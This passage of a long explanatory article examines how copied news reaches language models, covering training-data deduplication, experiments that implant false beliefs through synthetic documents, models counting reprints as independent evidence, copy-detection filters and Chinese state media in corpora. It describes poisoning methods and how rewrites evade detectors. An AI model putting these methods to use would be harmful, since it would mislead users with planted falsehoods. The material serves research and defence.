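| Odile Marsh | 3 | 40 | 120 |
| Her neighbour in the next state | 30 | 2 | 60 |

A model should rank Marsh above her neighbour if its ranking depends on raw mentions, and below if it depends on distinct stories. Researchers could test this by grouping the near-copies in an open corpus, finding a few hundred such pairs with similar Wikipedia page views, and asking the model about each pair, as Mozafari and colleagues did. They would have to count only the copies left after cleaning, and rewritten copies would still be counted as new stories.

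Page views wouldn't account for every difference in fame, and editors may reprint stories about people they already consider important. Training two small models, one with all the copies and one with each story only once, would give a clearer answer. If the first model ranked Marsh above her neighbour and the second didn't, copying would be the most likely reason.

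## Does repeating a claim in training make a model believe it?

Experiments with invented people show that exact repetition can teach a model to recite a text without teaching it to use the information in it. For example, a model might recite Odile Marsh's sentence word for word but be unable to answer a student who asks how healthy the lakes in her state are. To answer, the model has to connect the state with the condition of its lakes, however the student words the question, rather than just continue a familiar string of words.

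### Biographies that models could recite but not use

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each biography had six sentences, always in the same order, covering the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on these biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

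With one biography per person, the models learned to predict the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. More than half of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A larger model that trained on each biography 1,350 times also failed. Varying the text helped far more:

| Training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography per person | 9.7% |
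| Five versions with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five versions with different wording and order | 96.6% |
| One biography per person, plus questions and answers about half of the people from the start | 86.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to check when the models' internal activity first revealed each fact. In models trained on one version, the probe's accuracy at identifying the employer stayed around 2% from the person's name until the word just before the employer's name. The models had apparently learned to predict the employer from everything that came before it, including the birth date and the university. A question contains only the name, so those cues are missing. In models trained on five varied versions, the probe could identify all six facts almost perfectly right after the name.

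Two other results suggest that real models have less trouble with a single version. First, the problem mostly disappeared when the models trained on questions from the start (last row of the table). Web text also contains questions and answers, although they made up 80% of the entries in this experiment. Second, when Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they call celebrities, with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the people with only one version rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The models had apparently learned from the celebrities to store facts with a name, and did the same for everyone else. Adding a general corpus instead didn't help, so the varied text had to resemble the biographies.

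### What this suggests about reprints and rewrites

Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test news, so applying their results to it is an inference. Exact reprints of the Marsh story should mainly help a model recite her quote, while rewrites should do more to make it say, when asked, that half the lakes are dead. The edits that client papers make probably add little to this second effect, because they leave most sentences unchanged and in the same order. A newsroom that rewords the story usually changes both the wording and the order.

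If this is right, deduplication removes the copies that contribute least to belief. It makes the quote harder for the model to recite, but it misses rewrites, so most of the text that could help the model use the claim stays in the corpus.

The celebrity result weakens this inference. A large model has trained on varied text about thousands of politicians, so it may be able to use a claim that appeared in its training data in only one wording. Rewrites may also have limits, since paraphrases did poorly on the reasoning tests by Slocum and colleagues.

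### Replacing 52 facts that models already knew

Allen-Zhu and Li's models had no earlier knowledge to overcome. Churina and colleagues instead tried to replace what pretrained models had already learned. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest. Some statements gave the true answer (the cheetah) and the rest gave a plausible false one (the tiger). The training text consisted entirely of these statements, written in varied styles.

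The researchers varied the share of false statements and measured belief with the log-probability gap described earlier. They also sorted the models' written answers into true, false and neither. The last column of the table shows, for one of the larger models, the average gap between the scores of the true and false answers near the end of the model's processing. A negative number means the false answers scored higher on average.

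| Share of statements that were false | Written answers that were false | Average gap in the late layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | About −1.5 |
| 90% | More than 55% | About −4.5 |
| 100% | More than 55% | About −7.3 |

A gap of −7.3 means the model gives the first token of the false answer about 1,500 times the probability it gives the first token of the true one. The largest model had the highest share of false answers, about 64%. The detailed results for the 50% condition are lower than the "over 55%" that the paper's abstract gives for the whole range from 50% to 100%.

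The share of answers that were neither true nor false stayed at roughly 25% to 35%, so the models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one instead of becoming unsure. When true and false statements were equally common, between a third and a half of the answers were still true. The models' earlier knowledge therefore gave the truth at most a modest advantage.

A model's belief about an individual fact tended to flip suddenly after a long period without change. When all the statements were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. With four passages per step and 52 facts, that is roughly 77 passages per fact, and a widely copied story could appear that many times. But the models were trained on those passages with no other text in between, whereas a news story is a tiny part of a pretraining corpus.

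To find where the change happened, Churina and colleagues examined the models' layers, which are their successive processing stages. In a model with 36 layers, the preference for false answers appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36. Replacing a late layer's activity with activity from the unaltered model restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. Because the replacement activity came from the unaltered model, this result doesn't show that the altered model retained the true answers. Late layers are also close to the output, so replacing their activity is likely to change the answer.

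The experiment is good evidence that repeated false statements can displace a known fact, but it can't isolate the effect of the number of copies, because the researchers removed true statements whenever they added false ones. They also varied the wording throughout and didn't test exact reprints for comparison. The training also damaged the models more generally. Their scores on a common-sense test fell sharply, and after longer training their explanations of their false answers turned into repetitive fragments.

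### Learning a lie once or eleven times

Metales and colleagues more directly compared the effect of many copies with that of one. They continually trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on a simulated thirty-day stream of news reports. The stream contained 400 true facts about invented people, 100 genuine updates to facts the model knew, and 171 lies. About half the lies were about invented people, and the rest contradicted known facts. Each lie appeared in one original report and ten exact copies.

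One version of the model learned from every report, while another learned each claim only from its first appearance. Neither had a filter to keep out lies.

| What the model had learned by the end | Every report | First report only |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about invented people | 86% | 83% |
| Lies about known facts | 100% | 98% |
| True facts about invented people | 82% | 82% |

The difference for invented people was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.1). If belief simply grew with the number of copies, eleven reports should have had a much larger effect than one. Metales and colleagues conclude that repetition matters little once a model has learned a lie.

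That conclusion fits the experiment, but "once" doesn't mean the model saw the claim only one time. The model trained on the reports in groups of 16, each mixed with 32 claims it had accepted earlier. Training drew 128 examples from each set of 48, so the model saw a new claim two or three times on average before the next group arrived, and it could see it again whenever the software replayed it.

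Each example also contained only a short opening, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of", and the answer, "Lima". The main training signal came from the answer alone, whereas in a 600-word news story a model also has to predict hundreds of other words. The first report in the simulation may therefore have taught the model much more than one article would in pretraining, and left little for the copies to add. For lies about known facts, the copies could have added at most two points.

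The main comparison also used only three simulated streams and one small model, and training changed only a small set of added parameters. The invented people had no earlier coverage that could support or contradict the lies. The result is evidence against a simple rule that more copies mean more belief, but it doesn't show that forty reprints have no effect in ordinary pretraining.

### Beliefs built from thousands of documents

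Slocum and colleagues needed far more text to implant a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on different numbers of machine-written documents, each about 500 tokens long, that supported a false claim. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. More documents continued to help with the least plausible claims.

The researchers also reduced the number of different documents while keeping the amount of training fixed, so the model read each one more often. A much smaller set worked about as well for the more plausible claims, but worse for claims that plainly contradicted basic knowledge. Belief in one such claim fell from 80% to 50% when they replaced 40,000 documents with 2,000 repeated ones.

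These results suggest that repeating exact copies of documents can strengthen a belief if the documents differ from one another. But even the smaller set was far more varied than one agency story and its reprints, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a single story copied thousands of times.

The apparent credibility of the sources made little difference. The researchers replaced the invented experts and institutions in the documents with real, well-known ones, or removed them, and belief in the claims stayed about the same. So there is no sign here that a model believes a claim more because someone famous made it. A famous speaker's claim may still have more influence because it appears more often and in more varied text.

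The resulting beliefs could be hard to change. When a second model argued against a claim over four turns, the trained models usually defended it, unless the claim was among the least plausible. Giving a reasoning model more time to think hardly helped. In at least 90% of cases, it kept the position it took early in its reasoning. Larger models believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, so these results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear with size.

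In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 versions of an eight-billion-parameter model, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. These versions stuck to their facts under pressure better than a model trained to accept any fact placed in a special part of the prompt. But they became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. Heavy training on one claim can evidently change a model in ways unrelated to that claim. A few hundred copies of a news story, spread through trillions of tokens, may not have the same effect.

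### Warnings, corrections and denials

News outlets also copy denials and fact-checks, which usually repeat the false claim. Unlike a careful reader, a model trained on these articles may learn the claim without learning that it was denied or found false. Scholten and colleagues predict something like this from their theory, because training treats all text as valid.

Slocum and colleagues added a notice to the top of every training document saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief only in the least plausible claims. The models could easily identify such documents as untrustworthy when asked directly, but they didn't apply this ability during training.

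In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) used much stronger warnings. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on documents about each claim, then asked it 50 questions per claim, some of which tested whether it would use the claim indirectly. This model is much larger than those in the Churina and Metales experiments. The last row of the table covers only two claims, and the other rows are averages over several.

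| Training documents | Belief in the false claim |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| The claim without warnings | 92.4% |
| Several sentences of warning before and after the text | 88.6% |
| Warnings plus the true facts, such as the real winner's name | 39.9% |
| A denial in the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win" | 0% and 7% |

When the researchers put the documents with warnings into the prompt instead of the training data, belief was only 15.3%. The model could therefore understand the warnings when it read them, but they hardly mattered in training. The effect persisted even with warnings immediately before and after every sentence about the claim, or with labels describing the story as fiction or giving it a 3% chance of being true. It also appeared in GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

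The 7% in the last row is for Brennan Holloway, an invented man. After training on documents that denied he was a dentist, the model also denied it in open-ended answers. But when it had to fill in a blank for his job, it still tended to write "dentist", because the denials had taught it to associate his name with the profession.

For news, this suggests that the form of a correction matters more than its prominence. A fact-check that prints Marsh's quote in full under the word "False" resembles the warnings that had little effect. Adding the true figure, a tenth of the lakes, should help somewhat. Putting the denial in the sentence itself, as in "Marsh did not take a bribe", should work best. But if hundreds of outlets print that sentence and the training data contains little else about Marsh, the model may still link her name to bribery. Nobody has tested any of this with real fact-checks.

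An informal experiment in *gabeorosan's Shortform* also found that plain warnings had little effect, but belief fell clearly when a credible expert called the claim false or when the text appeared under a known fiction writer's name. If this holds, fact-checks that quote experts may work better than plain warnings, but the post gives few details.

In an online discussion of their paper, Mayne and colleagues mention rough tests in which models sometimes repeated a retracted scientific paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but reported the retraction when asked about the paper itself. This could be the same effect outside controlled experiments. But the models may also have learned the conclusions from copies made before the retraction, which carried no notice.

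Some readers doubted that the effect occurs in pretraining, since models would then think Harry Potter was real. One of the researchers replied that it is hard to tell what models learned from the stories alone, because many documents describe Harry Potter as fiction. The researcher also recalled an unpublished test in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the more far-fetched claims ended up near zero. If ordinary pretraining works similarly, widely copied denials could offset widely copied claims, as long as the denials are also made within the sentence.

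### Well-documented facts and unknown ones

Slocum and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of claims that contradict what a model knows with claims about which it knows little. They sorted 24 false claims into four groups:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025
- false but conceivable accounts of earlier events
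- technical claims that seem plausible until someone examines them
- claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

The first two groups were the easiest to implant and the last was the hardest. The probability a model gave to the false version before training explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well implanting worked. In a strict test, probes could tell most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, but they failed to do so for every claim about events after the training data ended. Many of these claims were already plausible to the models, however, because the real events had been surprising and did not happen in the false versions.

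Churina and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, with concrete and widely known facts shifting more than specialised ones. They don't explain why, but their false answers may have been easier to accept. A model can come to believe that hockey players hit a ball without changing much else it knows, whereas an inverse cube law of gravity would conflict with much of physics. They also measured which of two short answers the model preferred, and that preference can change without the model holding the new belief under challenge. The same caveat applies to the simulated news stream, where the model learned almost all the lies about known facts.

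So training on many true statements doesn't always prevent a model from adopting a false one, at least when further training concentrates on the false version. In ordinary pretraining, the true statements stay in the corpus and compete with the false ones. A copied story that placed Paris in another country would compete with millions of other pages.

For many claims about prominent people, the training data contains much less competing text. It may cover Marsh's career in detail but include almost nothing about her state's lakes. If she makes her remark shortly before the developer collects the data, the agency story and its copies may be nearly all the text that connects the state with dead lakes. The experiments suggest that such a claim is easier to implant than one that contradicts a well-known fact, though none of them measured how much the reprints would add to the effect of the first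 report.

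## Do models count copies as separate evidence when they read them?

Chatbots also answer from pages they look up while the user waits, and removing duplicates from the training text doesn't remove copies from those pages. A student who asks about the lakes in Odile Marsh's state may get an answer based on five search results that are all copies of one agency story. A careful reader would treat the five as one source, but in experiments, some language models treated copies as further confirmation. A simple rule of probability shows how large their error was.

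### What another report is worth

Suppose there is a rumour that Marsh will resign. Bayes' rule gives the odds that it's true after several independent reports:

new odds = old odds × R₁ × R₂ × R₃ …

Each R is the probability of that report if the rumour is true, divided by its probability if the rumour is false. Say the odds that the rumour is true start at 1 to 9, and a newsroom that investigates will report the resignation 80% of the time if it's true and 20% of the time if it isn't. R is then 4 for each newsroom's report.

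Once an agency has published the report, a website that automatically reprints the agency's stories is equally likely to carry it whether or not Marsh is resigning. The copy's R is therefore 1, and the odds don't change.

| What the reader finds | Odds | Probability that the rumour is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| One report and two copies | 4 to 9 | 31% |
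| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% |

Many reports fall somewhere between copies and independent work. Two papers might interview the same aide but each check one detail. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for estimates whose errors follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ with one another. In that case k estimates are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

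independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, forty estimates are worth just under two, and no number of further ones will bring the total above two.

They also calculate how much evidence yes-or-no reports provide when each is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and one if they are exact copies. So counting each source once is correct for reprints, but it discards evidence when the reports contain some independent work.

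### Four models judge claims about invented people

Metales and colleagues tested how models respond to copies in a prompt. For each of 80 lies about people who don't exist, they showed each model one or more reports from invented outlets and asked whether the claim was true or false. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the lies. The table gives the share they accepted after reading reports.

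| Model | 1 report | 3 copies, 3 outlets | 10 copies, 10 outlets | 3 copies, 1 outlet | 3 wordings, 3 outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 0% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 62% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 61% | 100% |

If the models followed the probability rule, they would accept a claim no more often after reading three copies of a report than after reading one. Two extra copies made Llama 3.2 and phi4 far more likely to accept a lie. With phi4, 55 of the 80 lies went from rejected to accepted and none went the other way. Gemini 2.5 Flash already believed almost anything after a single report, so extra copies could make little difference.

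The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 64% to 76%, was not statistically significant, but Metales and colleagues found a larger rise when they also let the model answer "Unsure". It then called 11% of the lies true after one report and 59% after three copies. In the same test, phi4 went from 33% to 96%. A model that has to choose between true and false may guess "true" after one report, and the copies then make it more certain without changing its answer.

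More copies didn't always make models believe more lies. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer with ten copies than with three. Some of phi4's drop comes from the scoring, because its reasoning sometimes ran past the length limit and those answers counted as rejections. Excluding those answers, phi4 accepted 61% of lies with ten copies instead of 50%, still far below the 90% it accepted with three. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the drop either, at least for phi4, which accepted 93% when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Perhaps ten identical texts look suspicious, but the experiment can't show that.

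The number of outlets strongly affected the two smaller models. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies when all three copies came from one outlet. Counting outlets is a poor way to recognise independent evidence in news, because papers print the same agency story under their own names.

Attributing a lie to well-known news organisations didn't make it more believable. When the three identical reports came from Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to 50%. This is sensible, since rival news organisations rarely publish the same words. Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted differently worded reports more often than identical ones, and it accepted every lie when the wording differed. Trusting differently worded reports more is sensible if separate reporters wrote them, but it means a rewritten agency story would probably persuade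 the model more than a reprint.

The models could not tell whether a claim about an invented person was true, and they accepted true claims at nearly the same rates as lies. Reports had less effect when a lie contradicted something the models had already learned. phi4 accepted 7% of such lies without a report and 24% with three copies of one. So, as in training, a new rumour about a famous person is probably easier to plant than a false birthplace.

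These are small or older models, and they judged short claims rather than full articles, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over to the chatbots people use now.

### Telling a model that the reports share a source

As a remedy, Metales and colleagues added a note telling the models that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Llama 3.2 and phi4 still accepted about as many lies as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance rate fell to 79% with three copies and 20% with ten.

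Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every lie and also every true claim about an invented person. By the probability rule, the note should have returned its acceptance rate to 64%, the rate after one report, but the model seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim. When "Unsure" was an option, it gave that answer every time, which is easier to defend than rejection. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise any model's acceptance rate, so a publisher couldn't gain much here just by labelling its copies as independent.

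A table listing each report's outlet and original source, with no instruction, worked better than the note for two of the models. Llama 3.2 fell to 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 49%. phi4 stayed at 88%.

Shao and colleagues tested newer models on a more precise version of the problem. Each prompt contained six yes-or-no reports, three from each of two sources, and stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from the same source depended on one another. The correct probability could therefore be calculated from the prompt. The researchers compared that probability with the answers the models gave with and without an instruction to count only each source's earliest report.

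Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, which made their answers worse when the reports from each source had unrelated errors. Their average squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to being off by about 21 percentage points. The rule itself introduces almost exactly that much error, so the models' answers must have been very nearly right before the instruction.

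The instruction to "count each source once" made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were unrelated and better when the reports were exact copies. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of 744 cases with unrelated errors, yet its answers improved slightly. A developer who checks only whether a model follows the instruction could therefore make a good model worse.

The best of these models can weigh related reports correctly when the prompt states how the reports are related. A chatbot that reads search results has to work out those relationships from the pages, and the experiment didn't test whether it can. Shao and colleagues also cite two studies in which models could recognise signs of shared origin or reliability but didn't always use them.

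### Repetition in other experiments

Psychologists have long known that people rate a statement as more true if they have seen it before. They call this the illusory truth effect. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four models for it. Each model played a social media user and read five short feeds of four posts, with one statement repeated in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers ran this with 100 statements and had the models rate truth, importance, interest and sentiment in separate runs.

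| Model | Change in truth rating | Change in importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Only Gemma showed a large effect of repetition that was strongest for truth. Repetition raised Qwen's ratings on everything, most of all importance, which looks more like a general preference for the familiar. A model might therefore treat a much-repeated remark by Marsh as important without finding it more credible.

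The study compared five appearances with none, so it can't show whether five had more effect than one. The other posts in the feed also explained about a quarter of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as the statements themselves. Still, the models differed widely, as they did in the results from Metales and colleagues, so language models don't all respond to repetition in the same way.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a partial explanation for why one report can be enough. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve models, in which a tool, a user or another source proposed an answer. They describe the result as

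p(answer | evidence) ∝ q(answer)ʷ · exp(φ)

where q is the probability the model gave the answer beforehand, φ is a boost that only the proposed answer receives, and w is the weight on the model's earlier opinion. Bayes' rule requires w to be 1. In their arithmetic tests, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. So if a model at first finds the true answer ten times as probable as a false one, and w is 0.4, the ratio shrinks to about 2.5 before the boost to the false answer even counts.

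They also found that several pieces of evidence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. This is a mistake for independent reports, whose effects on the log-odds should add up in full, but it brings the result closer to correct for copies, which should have no extra effect. In logic problems, models that could correctly reject an invalid answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. The tests covered arithmetic, logic and science rather than news, but they are a reason to doubt that a chatbot will discount a copy merely because it can recognise one.

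A source's credibility may not outweigh repetition either. Metales and colleagues describe a study by Schuster and colleagues (2026) in which models preferred information from institutional sources, but repetition by a less credible source could reverse that preference. This could be consistent with the finding that famous agency names didn't raise acceptance, since a preference shows up when sources disagree, and every report in the experiment with invented people made the same claim.

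### Showing the model one report per copy chain

If a model can't discount copies, software can remove them before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues tried this in the simulated month of news described earlier, with its ten copies of each lie. This time, a second model, the judge, decided which claims the learning model would train on. The judge saw either all the reports so far, up to ten, or only the earliest report from each chain of copies that the software had detected.

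| Judge | Copied lies accepted, all reports | Copied lies accepted, one per chain | True claims accepted, all reports | True claims accepted, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

The filter reduced accepted lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and accepted truths by at most about 4 points. But Llama 3.2 accepted few truths without the filter, so 4 points was a seventh of them. Copies had also been leading it to accept true claims. Accepted lies fell least for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which needed only one report to accept a lie.

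Many lies still got through because the software missed some copies. It had a 92% chance of linking each edited reprint, so the chance of missing at least one of ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. When it missed one, the judge saw what looked like two separate sources. Someone spreading a lie could therefore raise the chance of a miss by sending out more copies.

The filter did nothing against reworded copies because this software can't link them. phi4 accepted 67% of reworded lies with or without the filter. The filter also can't help when two outlets agree to publish the same lie and each write their own article.

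Counting sources without a judge worked badly. A rule that accepted any claim with at least three reports accepted every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims, since most true stories in the simulation had fewer than three reports. A rule that required two separate chains accepted 57% of the copied lies and half of the true claims.

### Finding rewrites by their names and numbers

A rewrite changes the words of a story but usually keeps its names, dates and figures. A reporter who covers the same event independently tends to add new ones, such as another witness. Metales and colleagues used this difference to build an entity-novelty test:

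novelty = names, numbers and quotes in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all names, numbers and quotes in the later report

The software treats the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. Suppose a rewrite of the Marsh story contains ten such items, eight of which were in the agency's version. Its novelty is 0.2, so the software links it to that version. A reporter who visited the lakes might quote a biologist and cite a laboratory's measurements. If the reporter's article has ten items and six are new, its novelty is 0.6 and it counts as a separate source.

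The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 81% of Llama 3.2's. It wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. The instruction to keep every name and number made these rewrites easier to catch. When the researchers told phi4 to invent a few extra details, the test caught 74% of its rewrites.

The test did much worse on journalists' rewrites. It detected only 11 of the 63 reports that shared a source with an earlier one, or 17%. Their typical novelty was 0.57, not far below the 0.68 for independent reports, because reporters who rework an agency story or press release usually add names and figures. If forty newsrooms each add a local councillor's reaction to Marsh's remark, the test would probably treat most of them as separate sources for the remark. Simple overlap of wording was better at ranking these human-written reports, since some keep long passages from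 the source.

Counting names also can't detect what a report says about them. "The minister confirmed it" and "the minister denied it" get the same score.

In a final test, the researchers inserted claims into about 15,000 real news articles and ran both kinds of detection on them. The share of lies phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9% for reprints, from 67% to 14% for rewrites, and from 67% to 34% for rewrites with invented details. Detection also reduced the share of truths accepted, by 2.4 percentage points with phi4 as the judge and by 10 points with Llama 3.2.

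The result for reprints is too favourable because the same text-matching method had selected those chains. The result for rewrites doesn't have that problem, but all the rewrites came from phi4. A filter like this might work well against someone who uses a chatbot to reword one article many times, but much less well on ordinary news. Metales and colleagues suggest adding the clues journalists use, such as agency credits, shared ownership and time of publication.

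### What chatbots cite when they search

The audits described here show which pages real chatbots cite, and that copied or coordinated pages reach their answers. None of the audits varied the number of copies in the search results, so they can't show whether extra copies made an answer more confident.

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article, its publisher and its web address. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that over 60% of the answers were wrong. Some tools cited copies instead of the originals. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of Texas Tribune articles for three of ten excerpts, even though it had a partnership with the Tribune. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, although USA Today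 blocks its crawler. The report doesn't give the overall share of citations that led to copies, and the tools have since changed.

A chatbot can also cite both an article and its syndicated copy, as Claude did in one of a few spot checks by the search consultancy GSQi. A user who sees two links could easily think that two sources had independently confirmed the story.

More recent audits concern partisan websites that imitate local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a September 2026 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard collected 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots, and 48% cited at least one such site. The share ranged from 29% for Grok to 71% for ChatGPT. Only one answer identified a site as partisan, and in 8% of answers a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

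Left-leaning sites appeared in 36% of answers and right-leaning ones in 12%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. This fits the idea that publishers get cited because they publish more, though the audit didn't test other explanations. The prompts involved twelve of these sites, so the combined 48% probably overstates how often they appear in election answers generally. NewsGuard sells labels for unreliable sources, which gives it an interest in the result.

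A test NPR published a month later found something similar. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that when asked about close congressional races, ChatGPT cited a set of such sites in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. It belongs to a group of 37 sites, and NPR couldn't find out who runs them. If one organisation wrote all the articles separately, a copy detector would find no copies to merge, and a model might count several sites as independent newspapers.

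Some publishers do this on purpose to reach chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found a Moscow-based network called Pravda spreading falsehoods across the web to influence chatbots' answers. But flooding the web doesn't always work. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, though the standards differed. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false narrative as true, while a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page offered false information.

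Other sites soon copied or paraphrased Huo's NPR story about the fake newspapers. The public-radio stations WUKY in Kentucky, KUNC in Colorado and KGOU in Oklahoma republished it on their websites, a user posted its opening on the forum Free Republic, and Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) paraphrased it. A chatbot asked about the fake newspapers could therefore find six pages, including NPR's, that rest on one investigation. The stations' canonical addresses point to NPR's page, but search software would have to recognise from their text that the forum post and the paraphrase came from the same story.

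## Has copied news changed what models say about political leaders?

Copied news has probably changed what models say about China's leaders, but nobody knows whether it has done so for most other leaders. China's government writes articles that dozens of newspapers print, and a model trained further on such articles gave more favourable answers about the country's leaders and institutions. But the articles both praise the government and repeat one another, and no experiment has separated the effect of the praise from the effect of the repetition.

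### News that papers print on orders

The main evidence comes from the six studies by Waight and colleagues, which *Nature* published in May 2026. They used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought, the official doctrine named after China's leader.

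Scripted news is an extreme form of copied news. In a sample of 41,517 scripted articles, 6,499 came from scripts that at least 30 of a possible 46 newspapers had printed on a single day. By comparison, only 1% of the copy chains that Metales and colleagues found in English news reached more than ten outlets. Editors printed the scripts because they were following a directive, so the reprints don't show that many editors thought a story important.

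### Official wording in a cleaned corpus

To see whether this text reaches training data, Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. It holds 189 million Chinese documents, and its makers had already removed duplicates. The researchers compared each document with the state articles by their five-word sequences, using a measure called cosine similarity:

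cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are how many times sequence i occurs in texts A and B. The result is 0 if the texts share no sequence and 1 if they are identical. The researchers counted two texts as a match if the result was 0.2 or more.

Two articles can meet this threshold without sharing much text. If each has 400 words, each contains 396 sequences, and they match if they share 80, which a single copied passage of 84 words would supply. Their Jaccard similarity would be 0.11. With FineWeb's settings, MinHash would link about one such pair in three million, so ordinary deduplication leaves this kind of copying in place.

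The researchers set a low threshold because a crawled page often contains ads and other articles around the copied text. They also checked the threshold by hand. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one research assistant judged that 86% involved copying, from each other or from a shared source, and another judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese corpus, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. A model therefore learns about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from text that contains far more official wording than Chinese web text in general.

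Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, though the list of domains was incomplete. The ten domains with the most matches included the Beijing party committee's news site and the Xinhua news agency, along with the websites of a biotechnology company, a machinery maker and a publisher of online fiction. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes "the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts, and ordinary webpages" in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

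Most of the matches, however, share passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, and many are pages that combine several unrelated texts. Waight and colleagues think the spread of standard official language explains more of the matches than direct printing of the scripts does. A count of matches therefore measures how common the government's wording is, not how many copies of any one article a model trained on.

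The researchers report that documents matching state media were about 41 times as common as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This widely repeated comparison also needs care, because it counts every page that shares text with state media but only the pages that Wikipedia hosts. When the researchers applied the same text-matching rule to both, the ratio was about 12.

### Phrases and condolences that models completed

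The makers of GPT and Claude don't publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues tested those models for memorization. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were typical of the state articles and gave each model the first ten words of each. A phrase counted as memorized if turning the model's ending into the real one required changing less than 40% of the characters.

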